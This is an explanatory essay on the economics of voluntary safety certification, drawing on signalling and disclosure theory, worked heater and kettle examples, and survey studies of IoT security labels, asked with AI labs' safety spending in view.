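# Do voluntary safety certifications win customers and market share?

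## What a safety certificate is and how it could earn money

A voluntary safety certification is a statement by an outside body that a product or firm meets a safety standard the law does not require it to meet. Makers of kettles, ladders, cloud software and frozen fish all pay for certification, presumably because they expect more sales, a higher price, or access to customers who would otherwise not consider them. Economists have long studied whether certification brings these benefits. The question is newer for AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If buyers reward certified safety, a lab can recover some of its safety spending from its customers; otherwise, it needs another reason to spend the money.

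Safety certificates sometimes win customers, most dependably when a large buyer refuses to deal with anyone who lacks one. When a certificate has to persuade individual shoppers, the gain is smaller and less consistent than people's survey answers suggest, and higher sales do not always cover the cost. For AI labs, certificates therefore look useful for winning particular customers, but there is much less reason to think that safety spending as a whole will pay for itself.

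### What counts as a certificate

The name for a statement that a product meets a standard depends on who issues the statement. The seller is the first party, the buyer is the second, and anyone independent of both is a third party. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reserves "certification" for statements by third parties. A manufacturer vouching for its own goods issues a supplier's declaration of conformity, even if it hired an outside laboratory to run the tests. Such declarations are suitable when a failure would do little harm, or when penalties and recalls can deal with goods that fall short.

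The difference can be hard to see on a packet, since anyone can design a green leaf logo. According to the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), EU law will require sustainability labels shown to consumers to be backed by a public authority or a certification scheme from 27 September 2026. A trader may own the scheme whose label it displays, but a body independent of both the trader and the scheme owner must monitor compliance.

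Published ratings differ from voluntary certificates because the seller may have no say in them. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the economics, Dranove and Jin (2010) point out that some raters, such as *U.S. News & World Report* with its college rankings, work from public information and need no cooperation. A bad college therefore still gets a bad rank, whereas buyers can't tell from a missing certificate whether a kettle is bad or its maker never applied.

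Some marks that look voluntary are mandatory. EU law, for example, requires the CE mark on toys, electrical equipment and many other goods. The European Union's *CE marking* page describes the mark as the manufacturer's own statement, and no central EU body issues it. Manufacturers assess their own products where the law allows, but higher-risk products such as medical devices typically need an independent assessor.

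Most standards are voluntary, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025), but they become binding when a law or contract requires them. If a supplier's biggest customer writes a standard into the contract, the supplier must comply or find another customer. Its certificate still counts as voluntary because no law requires it.

### Marks on products and certificates for firms

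A product mark applies to a particular product, and the firm can show it to buyers, as with an electrical safety mark on a kettle or an organic label on a carton. Certifiers usually test samples before granting an electrical mark, and often continue checking afterwards. UL Solutions, the American company behind the UL safety mark, requires its customers to accept inspection and monitoring for as long as they use the mark. However, a mark covers only what its standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element. Meeting that standard gives no assurance that the pot is safe.

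A management-system standard sets out how a firm should organise its work. ISO 9001 does this for quality, ISO 45001 for health and safety at work, ISO 27001 for information security and ISO 42001 for AI. Auditors examine the firm's policies and records and check whether it follows its own procedures. They do not test the product, so a firm could hold ISO 9001 and still consistently make mediocre products. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, 542,527 for ISO 45001 and 96,709 for ISO 27001. It matters that quality certificates are the most common of these, because a sales gain from a quality certificate is only indirect evidence of what a safety certificate would do.

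The organization that writes a standard is often not the one that checks whether firms meet it. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes standards but does not issue certificates or let certified firms use its logo. Independent certification bodies audit the firms. Accreditation bodies check the certification bodies, though accreditation is optional. Other standards may belong to a trade association, a consumer group, a government, a purchasing agency or the certifier itself.

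The firm that wants the certificate usually pays for it. The World Bank's *Leveraging Standards for Development Outcomes*, part of the same 2025 report, puts the total cost of ISO 14001, the environmental-management standard, at about $3,000 for a small German company and up to $11,500 for a larger one. Firms often spend more on retraining staff, buying equipment and changing how they produce things than on the fee. The same chapter puts the average fixed cost of compliance at about $425,000 per firm in developing countries, but that number comes from a study of exporters facing foreign technical regulations, so it doesn't represent the cost of a typical voluntary certificate.

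Because applicants pay, the certifier has a stake too. In its training slides, NIST describes the third party as having a financial interest in the assessment but no interest in the sale. Dranove and Jin trace this arrangement in the United States to 1894, when fire insurers set up a bureau that tested electrical fittings for a fee. That bureau became Underwriters Laboratories, and its commercial descendant, UL Solutions (2026), reported more than $3 billion in revenue for 2025.

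### Why a buyer might want somebody else's word

A buyer can see the kettle's colour in the shop and finds out how fast it boils on the first morning, but may never learn whether its cut-out would prevent a fire if it boiled dry. Economists call colour a search attribute, boiling speed an experience attribute and the cut-out's reliability a credence attribute, meaning a quality that buyers cannot judge even after using the product. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence".

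The term "credence good" has since acquired two meanings. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, use it for services where the customer does not know what he needs and has to trust the expert's diagnosis. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, describe a second usage, for cases where buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it. Product safety mostly fits the second usage. Even after an accident, buyers may not know whether the product was safe, because, as Dranove and Jin observe, owners often struggle to connect a failure with a defect in the product.

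Sellers can also reassure buyers with a brand or a warranty, but a brand takes years to build and a warranty usually covers little beyond outright breakdown. A certificate may therefore be worth most to an unknown firm. A demanding certificate can work as what economists call a signal, which shows a firm's hidden quality because a low-quality firm would find it too costly to copy.

### Five ways a certificate can pay

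The most obvious return is more units sold: some people who would have bought another kettle, or none, pick the certified one.

A certificate could also earn money through a price premium, the extra amount buyers pay for a certified product over an otherwise similar uncertified one. A firm might hold its price and sell more without earning a premium, or it might charge more, sell slightly fewer and still make more profit.

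A certificate can also get a firm past a gatekeeper, meaning a large buyer, retailer, insurer or government that refuses to deal with uncertified suppliers. This can work even if shoppers have never heard of the certificate. Dranove and Jin note that many American health insurers will not reimburse treatment at hospitals that lack credentials. The World Bank calls standards an "entry ticket" for local firms hoping to supply multinationals. One reason, according to an interview in CEN-CENELEC's *The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards* (2026), is that a certificate spares an importer the expense of checking each supplier individually.

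Certification may also lower costs. A firm that tightened its procedures to pass an audit may have fewer accidents and less waste, and its insurer may charge it less. Insurers have reason to care about safety; fire insurers founded UL's predecessor.

Finally, a certificate may limit a firm's losses from recalls, lawsuits and departing customers after an incident, because the firm can at least show a court or a customer that an outsider had checked its work. This benefit is hard to find in ordinary sales data because it doesn't appear in most years, though it may be very large in a year with an incident.

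A certificate can increase sales, support a higher price or win a gatekeeper's approval only if somebody sees it. Lower costs and avoided losses come largely from making a safer product, so a kettle maker could get much of that benefit by fitting a better cut-out and skipping the audit. None of this rewards the firm for preventing a fire in a neighbour's flat. That benefit is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. The firm has no commercial reason to count it unless a court or an insurer puts a price on it.

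### More sales, less profit

Suppose a maker sells 10,000 kettles a year at $30 each. Each one costs $24 to make, so the annual profit is $60,000. To earn a safety mark, the maker has to fit a better cut-out, which adds $1 per kettle, and pay $5,000 a year for testing and inspection. If sales then rise by 10 per cent, revenue climbs from $300,000 to $330,000, but profit falls to $50,000. At an unchanged price, sales would have to rise by 30 per cent to bring profit back to $60,000.

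If a more persuasive mark raises sales by 40 per cent, profit goes up to $65,000 and the mark has paid for itself. But if all 4,000 extra buyers came from a rival that also used to sell 10,000 kettles on the same terms, the market has not grown, and the rival's profit has dropped from $60,000 to $36,000. The rival's sensible response is to certify too. If that wins its customers back, each firm sells 10,000 kettles again and earns $45,000.

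| Situation | Kettles sold by the first maker | Its revenue | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody certified | 10,000 | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| First maker certified, sales up 10% | 11,000 | $330,000 | $50,000 |
| First maker certified, sales up 40% | 14,000 | $420,000 | $65,000 |
| Both makers certified | 10,000 | $300,000 | $45,000 |

Customers get safer kettles at the old price, but both makers would be richer if neither had started. The makers do better if the mark brings in people who had avoided kettles altogether, or if buyers accept a higher price. But buyers may not pay enough extra. The World Bank collected 28 studies of firms that adopted standards, and mentions a couple in which profitability fell because the price premium did not cover the cost of compliance.

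### Did the certificate do it?

Certified firms often outsell uncertified ones, but that alone is weak evidence that certification increases sales, because the two groups may have differed before certification. This is called a selection effect. Larger firms can more easily absorb the fixed costs, and the World Bank finds that they are more likely to adopt standards. Well-run firms probably find audits easier to pass. Sales may even lead to certification, as when a firm seeks a certificate because it has just won an export contract.

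Statistical adjustment can only account for differences between firms that have been measured. When the World Bank compares the sales of firms with and without a voluntary standard, it adjusts for employment, capital intensity and sector, but it has no measure of management quality. All twelve evaluations of sales growth in its collection report a gain, but a third of them used no econometric framework. Researchers have three main ways to improve on these comparisons.

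A randomised experiment lets chance decide who gets the label. For example, a coin toss could decide whether each of a hundred shops sells a kettle with or without its safety label. Differences between the shops don't affect the coin toss, so with enough shops, a sales gap too large to be luck comes from the label. If shoppers spend their own money, the experiment also measures revealed preference (what people actually choose) rather than stated preference (what they say they would choose). However, a trial of a few weeks cannot show how a firm fares after five years of audits, and few firms would let chance decide whether they seek ISO 9001. Laboratory markets give researchers more control, but the setting is artificial. Dulleck and colleagues, who ran one with 936 participants, argue that researchers can vary several conditions there that they could not separate in field data.

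When certificates are not assigned at random, researchers usually estimate their effect with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in certified firms with the change in similar uncertified firms over the same period. Suppose certified kettle makers' average sales rose from $10 million to $12 million while similar uncertified makers' sales rose from $8 million to $9 million. Comparing only the final sales would put the certificate's effect at $3 million, but $2 million of that gap existed at the start. Certified makers grew by $2 million and the others by $1 million, so the estimated effect is $1 million. This method removes any fixed advantage, such as a better location, but not an advantage that was already growing. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that both groups would have grown by the same amount without the certificate. Similar growth in the years before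 certification makes that assumption more believable but cannot prove it.

An event study measures how an outcome, often a share price, departs from its expected path around a dated event. If a company's shares rise 3 per cent on the day it announces a certificate, and the movement of the wider market would have predicted 1 per cent, researchers attribute the other 2 per cent to the news. This works only if the announcement surprised investors and nothing else important, such as a merger rumour, affected the company that day. Even then, the result measures what investors expected the certificate to be worth, and they can be wrong.

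## When theory says a certificate should pay

A certificate can only earn money if buyers lack the information it supplies. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that this lack can stop trade entirely, using the example of used cars, where a "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. Suppose the cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer, so every car should find a buyer. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all the cars sell at one price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. If the price falls to 0.8, the best remaining cars leave the market and the average drops to 0.4, which is worth 0.6 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers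 than the price, so nobody sells a car.

Most markets don't collapse like this, but a milder version of the problem is common. Suppose buyers would pay $110 for an electric heater they knew to be safe and $90 for one they knew to be unsafe. Half of 100 equally large makers sell safe heaters, but buyers don't know which half, so every heater sells for $100. If one unsafe maker quietly fixes its product, the share of safe heaters rises by one percentage point, and buyers will pay 20 cents more for any heater. The maker that paid for the fix gets an extra 20 cents per heater, but so do its 99 rivals. This illustrates Akerlof's general point that the reward for quality goes mainly to the whole group of sellers.

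If a safe heater costs $102 to make, its makers lose money at a price of $100 and leave the market. The price then falls to $90.

### When only safe firms certify

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when a costly signal can solve this problem. In his model, employers can't observe how productive an applicant is. Education doesn't affect productivity, but able applicants need half as much money and effort to get it as the others do. If employers pay educated applicants more, the able ones may find education worthwhile while the rest do not. Employers are then right to believe that educated applicants are more productive. If education took the same money and effort for everyone, it couldn't separate the two groups.

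If only safe heater makers certify, buyers conclude that any maker without a certificate is unsafe, so a certified heater sells for $110 and an uncertified one for $90. The certificate is worth $20 per heater. Only safe makers will certify if certification costs them less than $20 per heater and costs unsafe makers more than that.

Suppose a certificate costs a safe maker $6 per heater and an unsafe maker $25, perhaps because the unsafe heater keeps failing the test. The safe maker nets $104 after paying for the certificate, $4 more than before. The unsafe maker would net $85 with a certificate and gets $90 without one, so it doesn't apply.

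If the certificate costs a safe maker $12 instead, the maker still certifies, because $98 is better than $90, but it ends up $2 worse off than it was before the scheme existed. Similarly, in Spence's numerical example, when half of the applicants are in each group, everyone, including the able, would prefer to have no signal.

Safe makers could avoid this trap if buyers kept treating uncertified heaters as average. If certification cost $12, a safe maker that certified alone would net $98 instead of $100, so none would go first. Spence calls buyers' beliefs like this one self-confirming, because nothing that happens in the market contradicts them. At that cost, the market could settle with either every safe maker certified or none. If certification cost $6, a safe maker that certified alone would net $104, so it would have a reason to go first.

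A safe firm also gains more from certification when most products on the market are dangerous. If nine in ten heaters are safe, the average price is $108, and a safe maker gains only if a certificate costs less than $2. If only one in ten is safe, the average price is $92, and a safe maker gains as long as the certificate costs less than $18.

All of this assumes that unsafe makers find the certificate expensive. If they can get it for $15 without fixing anything, for instance by sending the tester a hand-picked sample, some will do so, and the price of certified heaters will fall as buyers allow for the unsafe ones among them. The market settles when a third of unsafe makers have certified. A quarter of certified heaters are then unsafe, the certified price is $105, and unsafe makers net $90 whether they certify or not. If the certificate costs an unsafe maker only $8, every maker buys one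 and buyers learn nothing from it.

| Cost to a safe maker | Cost to an unsafe maker | Who certifies | Safe maker nets | Unsafe maker nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | No scheme | Nobody | $100 | $100 |
| $6 | $25 | All safe makers | $104 | $90 |
| $12 | $25 | All safe makers | $98 | $90 |
| $6 | $15 | All safe makers, a third of unsafe ones | $99 | $90 |
| $6 | $8 | Everyone | $94 | $92 |

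Spence noticed that an empty requirement like the one in the last row can survive indefinitely, because buyers would assume that any maker who dropped the certificate while others kept it was unsafe.

If the $15 paid for a real repair instead, the unsafe maker would have a heater worth $110 and net $95, and the whole market would become safe. So a certificate improves safety most when fixing the product is the cheapest way to pass. An audit of paperwork therefore looks weaker than a product test, since a careless firm can probably write good procedures almost as cheaply as a careful one. A later section covers the evidence on how often certified firms are actually safer.

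When certification changes nothing about the heaters, as in the $6 and $25 case, it mostly shifts money between makers. Safe makers gain $4 per heater, unsafe makers lose $10, and the industry as a whole loses what it spends on certificates. Certification produces a real gain if safe heaters cost $102 to make. Their makers would leave the market without certificates, but with a $6 certificate they can sell at $110, make a $2 profit per heater and stay.

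Certification can still hurt some good producers. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim (2019), in *Welfare Effects of Certification under Latent Adverse Selection*, model a market where good and bad products initially sell at a single price that covers the good producers' costs. When some good producers certify, the average quality of the remaining products falls, and so does their price, possibly below the cost of making a good one. Good producers that didn't certify may then have to close. In this model, free and perfectly accurate certification raises total welfare, but costly or inaccurate certification can reduce it.

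### Why good firms stay uncertified

In theory, if proof of quality were free, nearly every firm would provide it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller may be vague but can't lie, because buyers will eventually count the apples. If he says a box holds at least six, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since with seven he would have said seven. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. His best policy is to state the true number, even if he is a monopolist who will never see these customers again. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who chooses which facts to mention. If buyers can detect that he is withholding something, they assume it is very unfavourable,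 so he does best to reveal everything.

Imagine five heater makers whose products are worth $90, $95, $100, $105 and $110 to an informed buyer. If they all stay silent, each sells at the average of $100. The best maker can get $110 by proving its quality, which lowers the average of the other four to $97.50. The $105 maker then gains by proving its quality too, and this continues until only the worst maker has nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling.

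If a certificate costs $6, the process stops after the top two makers certify, and the other three sell at their average of $95. The maker of the $100 heater, the best of those three, would net only $94 with a certificate, so it doesn't get one. Dranove and Jin trace this result to models by Grossman and Hart and by Jovanovic, in which only sellers above some quality threshold pay to disclose.

Unravelling also needs buyers who draw the right conclusion from silence. If they value every silent maker's heater at $100, the three lower makers gain nothing from even a free certificate. Dranove and Jin observe that restaurants have usually not shown customers their hygiene reports until a regulation made them. In a model by Fishman and Hagerty, described in Levin, Peck and Ye's *Quality Disclosure and Competition* (2005), some buyers can see that a seller has disclosed something but can't interpret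 it. Sellers may then disclose nothing, even though disclosure would be free.

Competition can also discourage firms from disclosing quality. If two makers prove that their heaters are almost equally safe, they have little left to compete on except price. Levin and colleagues summarise a model by Board in which the slightly worse of two similar firms avoids that price competition by not disclosing its quality. It sells to customers who care less about quality, and both firms can charge more. In Levin and colleagues' own model, where disclosure costs money, two competing firms disclose less often than a monopolist selling both products would. The competing firms never disclose if the cost exceeds about 18 per cent of what the whole market would pay for the difference between the best and worst quality.

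Selling a product on its safety reminds people of the danger. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. The news could have shrunk the whole market.

Finally, some good firms have reasons not to prove their quality. In *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2019), employers differ in how well they can judge applicants directly, and some able workers skip the costly signal because the better-informed employers hire them anyway. A heater maker that sells to engineers might not need a certificate for the same reason. Dranove and Jin mention teaching hospitals that were reluctant to accept public ratings, since a hospital that is already full or can't raise its prices gains nothing from looking better. They also cite a model by Grubb in which a firm with a good score today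 stays silent because it fears having to publish a worse one later.

### Who pays the certifier

Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, find an advantage in having sellers pay for their own certificates, though the arrangement sounds like an invitation to corruption. In their model, when sellers pay, only those with good products buy certificates, so buyers learn something even when a certificate is missing. If buyers pay instead, they learn nothing unless they order a test. Sellers of bad products therefore sometimes charge the high price and hope that buyers won't check, and buyers do sometimes buy without checking.

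The certifier's incentives also depend on who pays. Buyers pay most for a test when they are most unsure, so a certifier that sells to buyers sets its fee to keep them unsure. It would earn more by selling to sellers, which is consistent with what certifiers usually do. Stahl and Strausz make an exception for subsidised testing, where the certifier charges less than its costs and having buyers pay may be better for society.

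Their result assumes that certifiers report honestly, and it doesn't account for tampering. They do mention the German product tester Stiftung Warentest, which used to order its samples from manufacturers. After it found that manufacturers had manipulated the samples, it started buying them off the shelf.

Other models give less reason to expect honest certification. Bond issuers choose and pay their own rating agencies, and Dranove and Jin point out that this may tempt an agency to rate generously to get the next job. Competition between certifiers can make the problem worse, because sellers shop around. Even if two certifiers make only honest mistakes, a seller that consults both and publishes the better result will look too good on average. Reputation is not a dependable safeguard either. Buyers may need a long time to tell an honest error from a deliberate one, and a certifier can build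 a good name and then exploit it. That problem is probably worse for safety than for most qualities, since serious accidents are rare and a lax certifier might go years before one exposes it.

A certifier may also choose to reveal very little, without lying. Stahl and Strausz discuss a model by Lizzeri (1999) in which a monopoly certifier makes the most money from certificates that reveal nothing. To see why, suppose the certifier charges all five heater makers the same fee, and ignore its own costs. If it publishes exact scores, its best fee is $7.50, which the top three makers will pay, so it earns $22.50 when each maker sells one heater. If it passes everyone, certified heaters sell for $100, and a maker without a certificate could get only $90. All five will therefore pay a $10 fee, and the certifier earns $50. Buyers aren't fooled, because they pay only the average value.

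Lizzeri's result depends on the single fee. If the certifier could charge the makers $20, $15, $10, $5 and nothing according to their scores, publishing exact scores would also bring in $50. Stahl and Strausz show that when fees can vary with the certificate, fully informative certificates always maximise the certifier's profit in their setting. So certifiers will not always blur their results, but a flat fee for a pass is a reason to be careful.

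Sellers can benefit from inaccurate certification. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025) studies two sellers and a certifier that sometimes makes mistakes. If both sellers are equally good and the certifier is accurate, buyers see no difference between them, and a price war eliminates their profits. A random mistake can make one seller look better and let it charge more. But mistakes also make certificates less informative, which narrows the price gap between good and bad products. If buyers care only about average quality, this loss outweighs the gain, and sellers earn more from accurate certificates. The result can reverse when buyers especially dislike disappointment, because they avoid the uncertain product and will pay more for the one with a good certificate.

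Shapiro and Vu also ran laboratory markets with 152 students in Vietnam, putting two sellers and two buyers in each group. Sellers earned more with inaccurate certificates than with accurate ones. The difference was modest when quality ranged from 50 to 100 and sizeable when it ranged from 80 to 100, where sellers were more alike. A laboratory market of students differs from a real industry, and the experiment measured sellers' profits rather than how certifiers behave. Still, the results suggest that firms with similar products may not push hard for a more accurate test.

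### How competition wears down the premium

Suppose that making and certifying a safe heater costs $14 more than making an unsafe one, and that buyers will pay $20 more for it. The first certified makers earn an extra $6 per heater. Makers of unsafe heaters and firms that don't yet make heaters can see this, and any of them can spend the $14. As more certified heaters go on sale, their makers undercut one another until the premium falls to $14. Buyers then keep the $6, and a certified maker earns no more per heater than an uncertified one.

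Price data may still show a premium for a certified product year after year, even if the extra money only covers the extra cost.

Existing rivals can reduce a premium even before new firms enter. In Levin and colleagues' model, if buyers discover that one of two products is worth $3 more than they had thought, its maker can raise its price by only $1, because the other maker cuts its price by $1 to keep customers. Sellers do worse in Shapiro and Vu's model, where buyers care only about quality and price. Two sellers with equally good, accurate certificates make no profit on their sales, and they have still paid for the certificates.

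A certified firm can keep its extra profit for longer if rivals find it hard to get certified too, perhaps because the necessary skills are scarce or certification takes years. Otherwise the profit goes mainly to firms that certify early. Fair trade coffee, covered in the section on price and sales records, is a real example of producers entering a certified market.

If competition removes the profit, it could also affect safety. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) begins with a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers maintain quality because they expect future prices above cost and don't want to lose them. A firm that earns no extra profit from its reputation has less to lose by lowering quality. Rasmusen thought the question of how free entry removes those profits was not fully resolved.

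### Harm to people who aren't buying

So far, the value of safety has meant what buyers will pay for it, which leaves out externalities such as a fire that spreads to a neighbour's flat.

Suppose a better cut-out makes a heater worth $20 more to its buyer and also spares the neighbours an average of $30 in fire damage. If the cut-out costs $35, fitting it is worthwhile overall, because the total benefit is $50. But a buyer who thinks only of her own home will pay only $20 extra, so the maker would lose $15 on every heater. Even a perfect certificate doesn't help, because the buyer may know exactly how much safer the neighbours would be and still decline to pay for their safety.

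People sometimes pay to benefit strangers, and Creane and colleagues cite fair trade and sustainable goods as products that buyers value partly for how firms make them. That willingness narrows the gap but may not close it. If buyers valued each dollar of their neighbours' safety at 10 cents, they would pay $23 for the cut-out, still $12 short of its cost. The same problem arises for AI labs to the extent that their products can harm people who never bought them.

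Certification might even draw effort away from protecting third parties. Dranove and Jin cite a model of mandatory disclosure in which firms that must report one aspect of quality invest more in it and less in others. A voluntary scheme that tested only what heater buyers care about could similarly lead makers to spend more on protecting users and less on protecting neighbours. The maker would fit the $35 cut-out only if a court or an insurer made the risk to neighbours cost it at least the missing $12 per heater.

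## What buyers say they would pay for safety labels

Shoppers can compare the picture quality of internet-connected cameras, but they can't see whether a stranger could hack into them. Several governments have created security labels to give buyers that information for connected home devices, such as cameras, thermostats and speakers. Researchers had no sales figures to show what the labels would be worth, so they asked people which devices they would choose and how much extra they would pay. The answers suggest a premium that is often between a quarter and two-fifths of a device's price, though real shoppers would probably pay less.

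### How a choice experiment works

In a choice experiment, people read descriptions of several products and pick the one they would buy. Researchers change the features and prices between questions and use the picks to work out how much each feature is worth to buyers. *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a standard device at £100 next to a premium one at £130. Someone who picks the premium device seems to value its better features at £30 or more.

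Suppose people choose between two cameras that are identical except that one has a safety label. The unlabelled camera costs £100, and the price of the labelled one varies. At £110, 69 per cent pick the labelled camera. The share falls to 60 per cent at £120 and 50 per cent at £130, so the label is worth about £30 to a typical participant.

Researchers usually get this number from a statistical model that gives each option a score. In this example, the label adds 1.2 points and each extra pound subtracts 0.04, so the label is worth 1.2 ÷ 0.04, or £30. If the labelled camera leads by *d* points, the model predicts that a share of 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) will pick it. At £110 the lead is 0.8 points, so the predicted share is 69 per cent.

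If a maker adds £30 to the price, though, bringing it to £130, half the people in the example buy the unlabelled camera.

### What people offered for secure devices

Johnson and colleagues recruited 3,000 UK adults online and excluded 82 who failed attention checks. Each person saw one of seven label versions and answered questions about buying two of four devices. Each question offered three versions of a device, at prices up to 40 per cent above normal, or the option of buying nothing.

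The most effective label combined a security icon with promises of a long period of security updates and no sharing of personal data with third parties. People would pay an estimated £42 extra for it on a £100 camera, nearly as much as the £48 they would pay for better features such as sharper video. The £42 estimate extrapolates slightly beyond the data, because the largest price difference anyone saw was £40.

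People also preferred a device graded D, on a scale from A to G, to one with no label. They even preferred a device whose label disclosed a short update period and data sharing. Only the G grade put people off, and that effect was clear only for cameras. If real shoppers reacted like this, a maker could gain from a fairly poor label as long as its rivals had none.

Blythe, Johnson and Manning (2020), in *What is security worth to consumers?*, used contingent valuation, a more direct method in which people state what they would pay. Each of 971 UK participants considered one device and typed in how much more they would pay to have either 50 or 90 per cent fewer security incidents.

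| Device | Johnson and colleagues: extra for the most effective label | Blythe and colleagues: average extra for better security |
|---|---|---|
| Security camera | £42 on £100 (42%) | £64 on £160 (40%) |
| Thermostat | £49 on £160 (31%) | £50 on £180 (28%) |
| Smart TV | £91 on £351 (26%) | £69 on £500 (14%) |
| Wearable or smart watch | £25 on £70 (36%) | £73 on £230 (32%) |
| Wi-Fi router | Not tested | £25 on £40 (63%) |

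Apart from televisions, the two studies found similar percentages despite using different methods, which is encouraging. But they share three authors, and both recruited participants from the same online panel, Prolific.

More worryingly, people offered a 90 per cent cut in incidents didn't promise to pay significantly more than people offered a 50 per cent cut. Someone who has ten incidents a year would still have five after the smaller cut but only one after the larger. Blythe and colleagues suggest that their sample may have been too small, or that participants couldn't judge the gain because nobody had told them how many incidents to expect. Either way, the amounts are a poor guide to what buyers would pay for a stricter standard.

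People also offered more when they had just been thinking about security. Participants who first ranked security features by importance offered an average of £78 for a safer camera, compared with £53 from those who hadn't.

In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2023) offered 180 American participants pairs of discount coupons for a $60 smart speaker or smoke detector. One pair was a $35 coupon for a device without security updates and a $20 coupon for the same device with automatic updates. Anyone who picked the smaller coupon gave up $15 for the updates. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they would select one of each person's choices at random and give them the coupon they had picked, so somebody who exaggerated could end up with a coupon they didn't want.

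Participants valued a single improvement, such as automatic updates instead of none, at about $12. When 50 of them compared complete labels for the speaker, they valued the most protective label at $34 more than one that disclosed nothing. That label combined five improvements, but Emami-Naeini and colleagues found that people would pay less for all five together than the sum of what they would pay for each. A maker therefore can't assume that each extra protection will earn as much as the first.

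The $34 is more than half the price of the speaker, a bigger share than the British surveys found for most devices. But it comes from a select group of 50 people who had all said they were interested in buying the speaker, and the researchers kept only people who understood every item on the labels. The speaker didn't exist, and participants received a $10 bonus instead of a coupon. Even if they believed the coupons were real, they didn't have to use them.

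A fraction of these premiums would cover the cost of a label. Emami-Naeini and colleagues cite a British government estimate that labelling costs from $4,000 to as much as $700,000 for a large device company. A maker that earned an extra $5 per device would recover the lower amount after 800 sales and the higher one after 140,000.

### Labels in Singapore, Finland and the United States

Singapore launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in 2020 with four security levels. By mid-February 2026, 870 products had earned the label, according to *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026), a factsheet from the country's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). The public product list on the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* page had 516 entries at about that time. Recent labels on the list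 last three years, so expired labels may explain some of the difference.

Even the figure of 870 overstates how many makers wanted the label for commercial reasons, because every home router sold in Singapore must meet Level 1. The government will raise that requirement to Level 2 by the end of 2027, according to CAICT, a Chinese research institute. MDDI is also reviewing whether to require an assessment for other devices, such as cameras.

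A government might not leave security to buyers because criminals can hijack devices such as routers to attack other people. MDDI reports that one global network of hijacked devices included more than 2,700 in Singapore. Blythe and colleagues' participants offered a larger share of the price for securing a router than for securing any other device, but the question covered only incidents they would suffer themselves, so their answers don't include the value of preventing harm to others.

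Finland also has a voluntary label, which its transport and communications agency introduced as the first in Europe. Singapore has mutual recognition agreements with Finland, Germany, South Korea, the UK and Japan. The one with Japan took effect on 1 June 2026, and Digital Watch's *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels* describes it as a way to streamline applications. A maker could spread much of the cost of one assessment over two markets.

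Products with the US Cyber Trust Mark are not yet in shops. In October, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Olivia Trusty of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, was taking charge of the rollout. A QR code with the mark will link to details such as how long the maker promises security support. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) describes a proposal, open for comment until 23 December, that would make manufacturers renew their certification every three years. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors and home security cameras.

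We can't tell from the number of labelled products whether they sell better. There are no sales of products with the American mark to study yet. In Singapore, researchers can't compare sales of routers that meet the standard with sales of routers that don't, because shops can't sell routers that don't meet it. They could still compare routers at different levels, or study cameras, for which the label is optional. Johnson and colleagues wrote that once a label existed, the logical next step would be to study real purchases.

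### How much people exaggerate

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Stated amounts are usually too high, since people don't have to pay them. Johnson and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by warning participants about it beforehand, a technique called cheap talk.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 28 studies that had measured stated and actual payments in the same way. The median stated amount was 1.35 times the actual one, and some ratios were far higher. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods*, reviewed 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21 per cent on average. They also found that indirect methods, such as choice experiments, overstated real payments by more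 than direct questions did. Johnson and colleagues expected the opposite, that not asking about money directly would reduce bias.

If people exaggerated by 21 per cent, the true premium for a labelled camera would be about £35, not £42. At the median ratio from the older review, it would be £31. Ordinary exaggeration would therefore still leave a large premium on a £100 camera.

Inattention may be a bigger problem than exaggeration, and correcting for exaggeration doesn't account for people who never notice the label. Johnson and colleagues' participants had only the features, the label and the price to consider, and they had just read an explanation of the label. A shopper also sees brands, reviews and special offers, on a box that already carries other marks.

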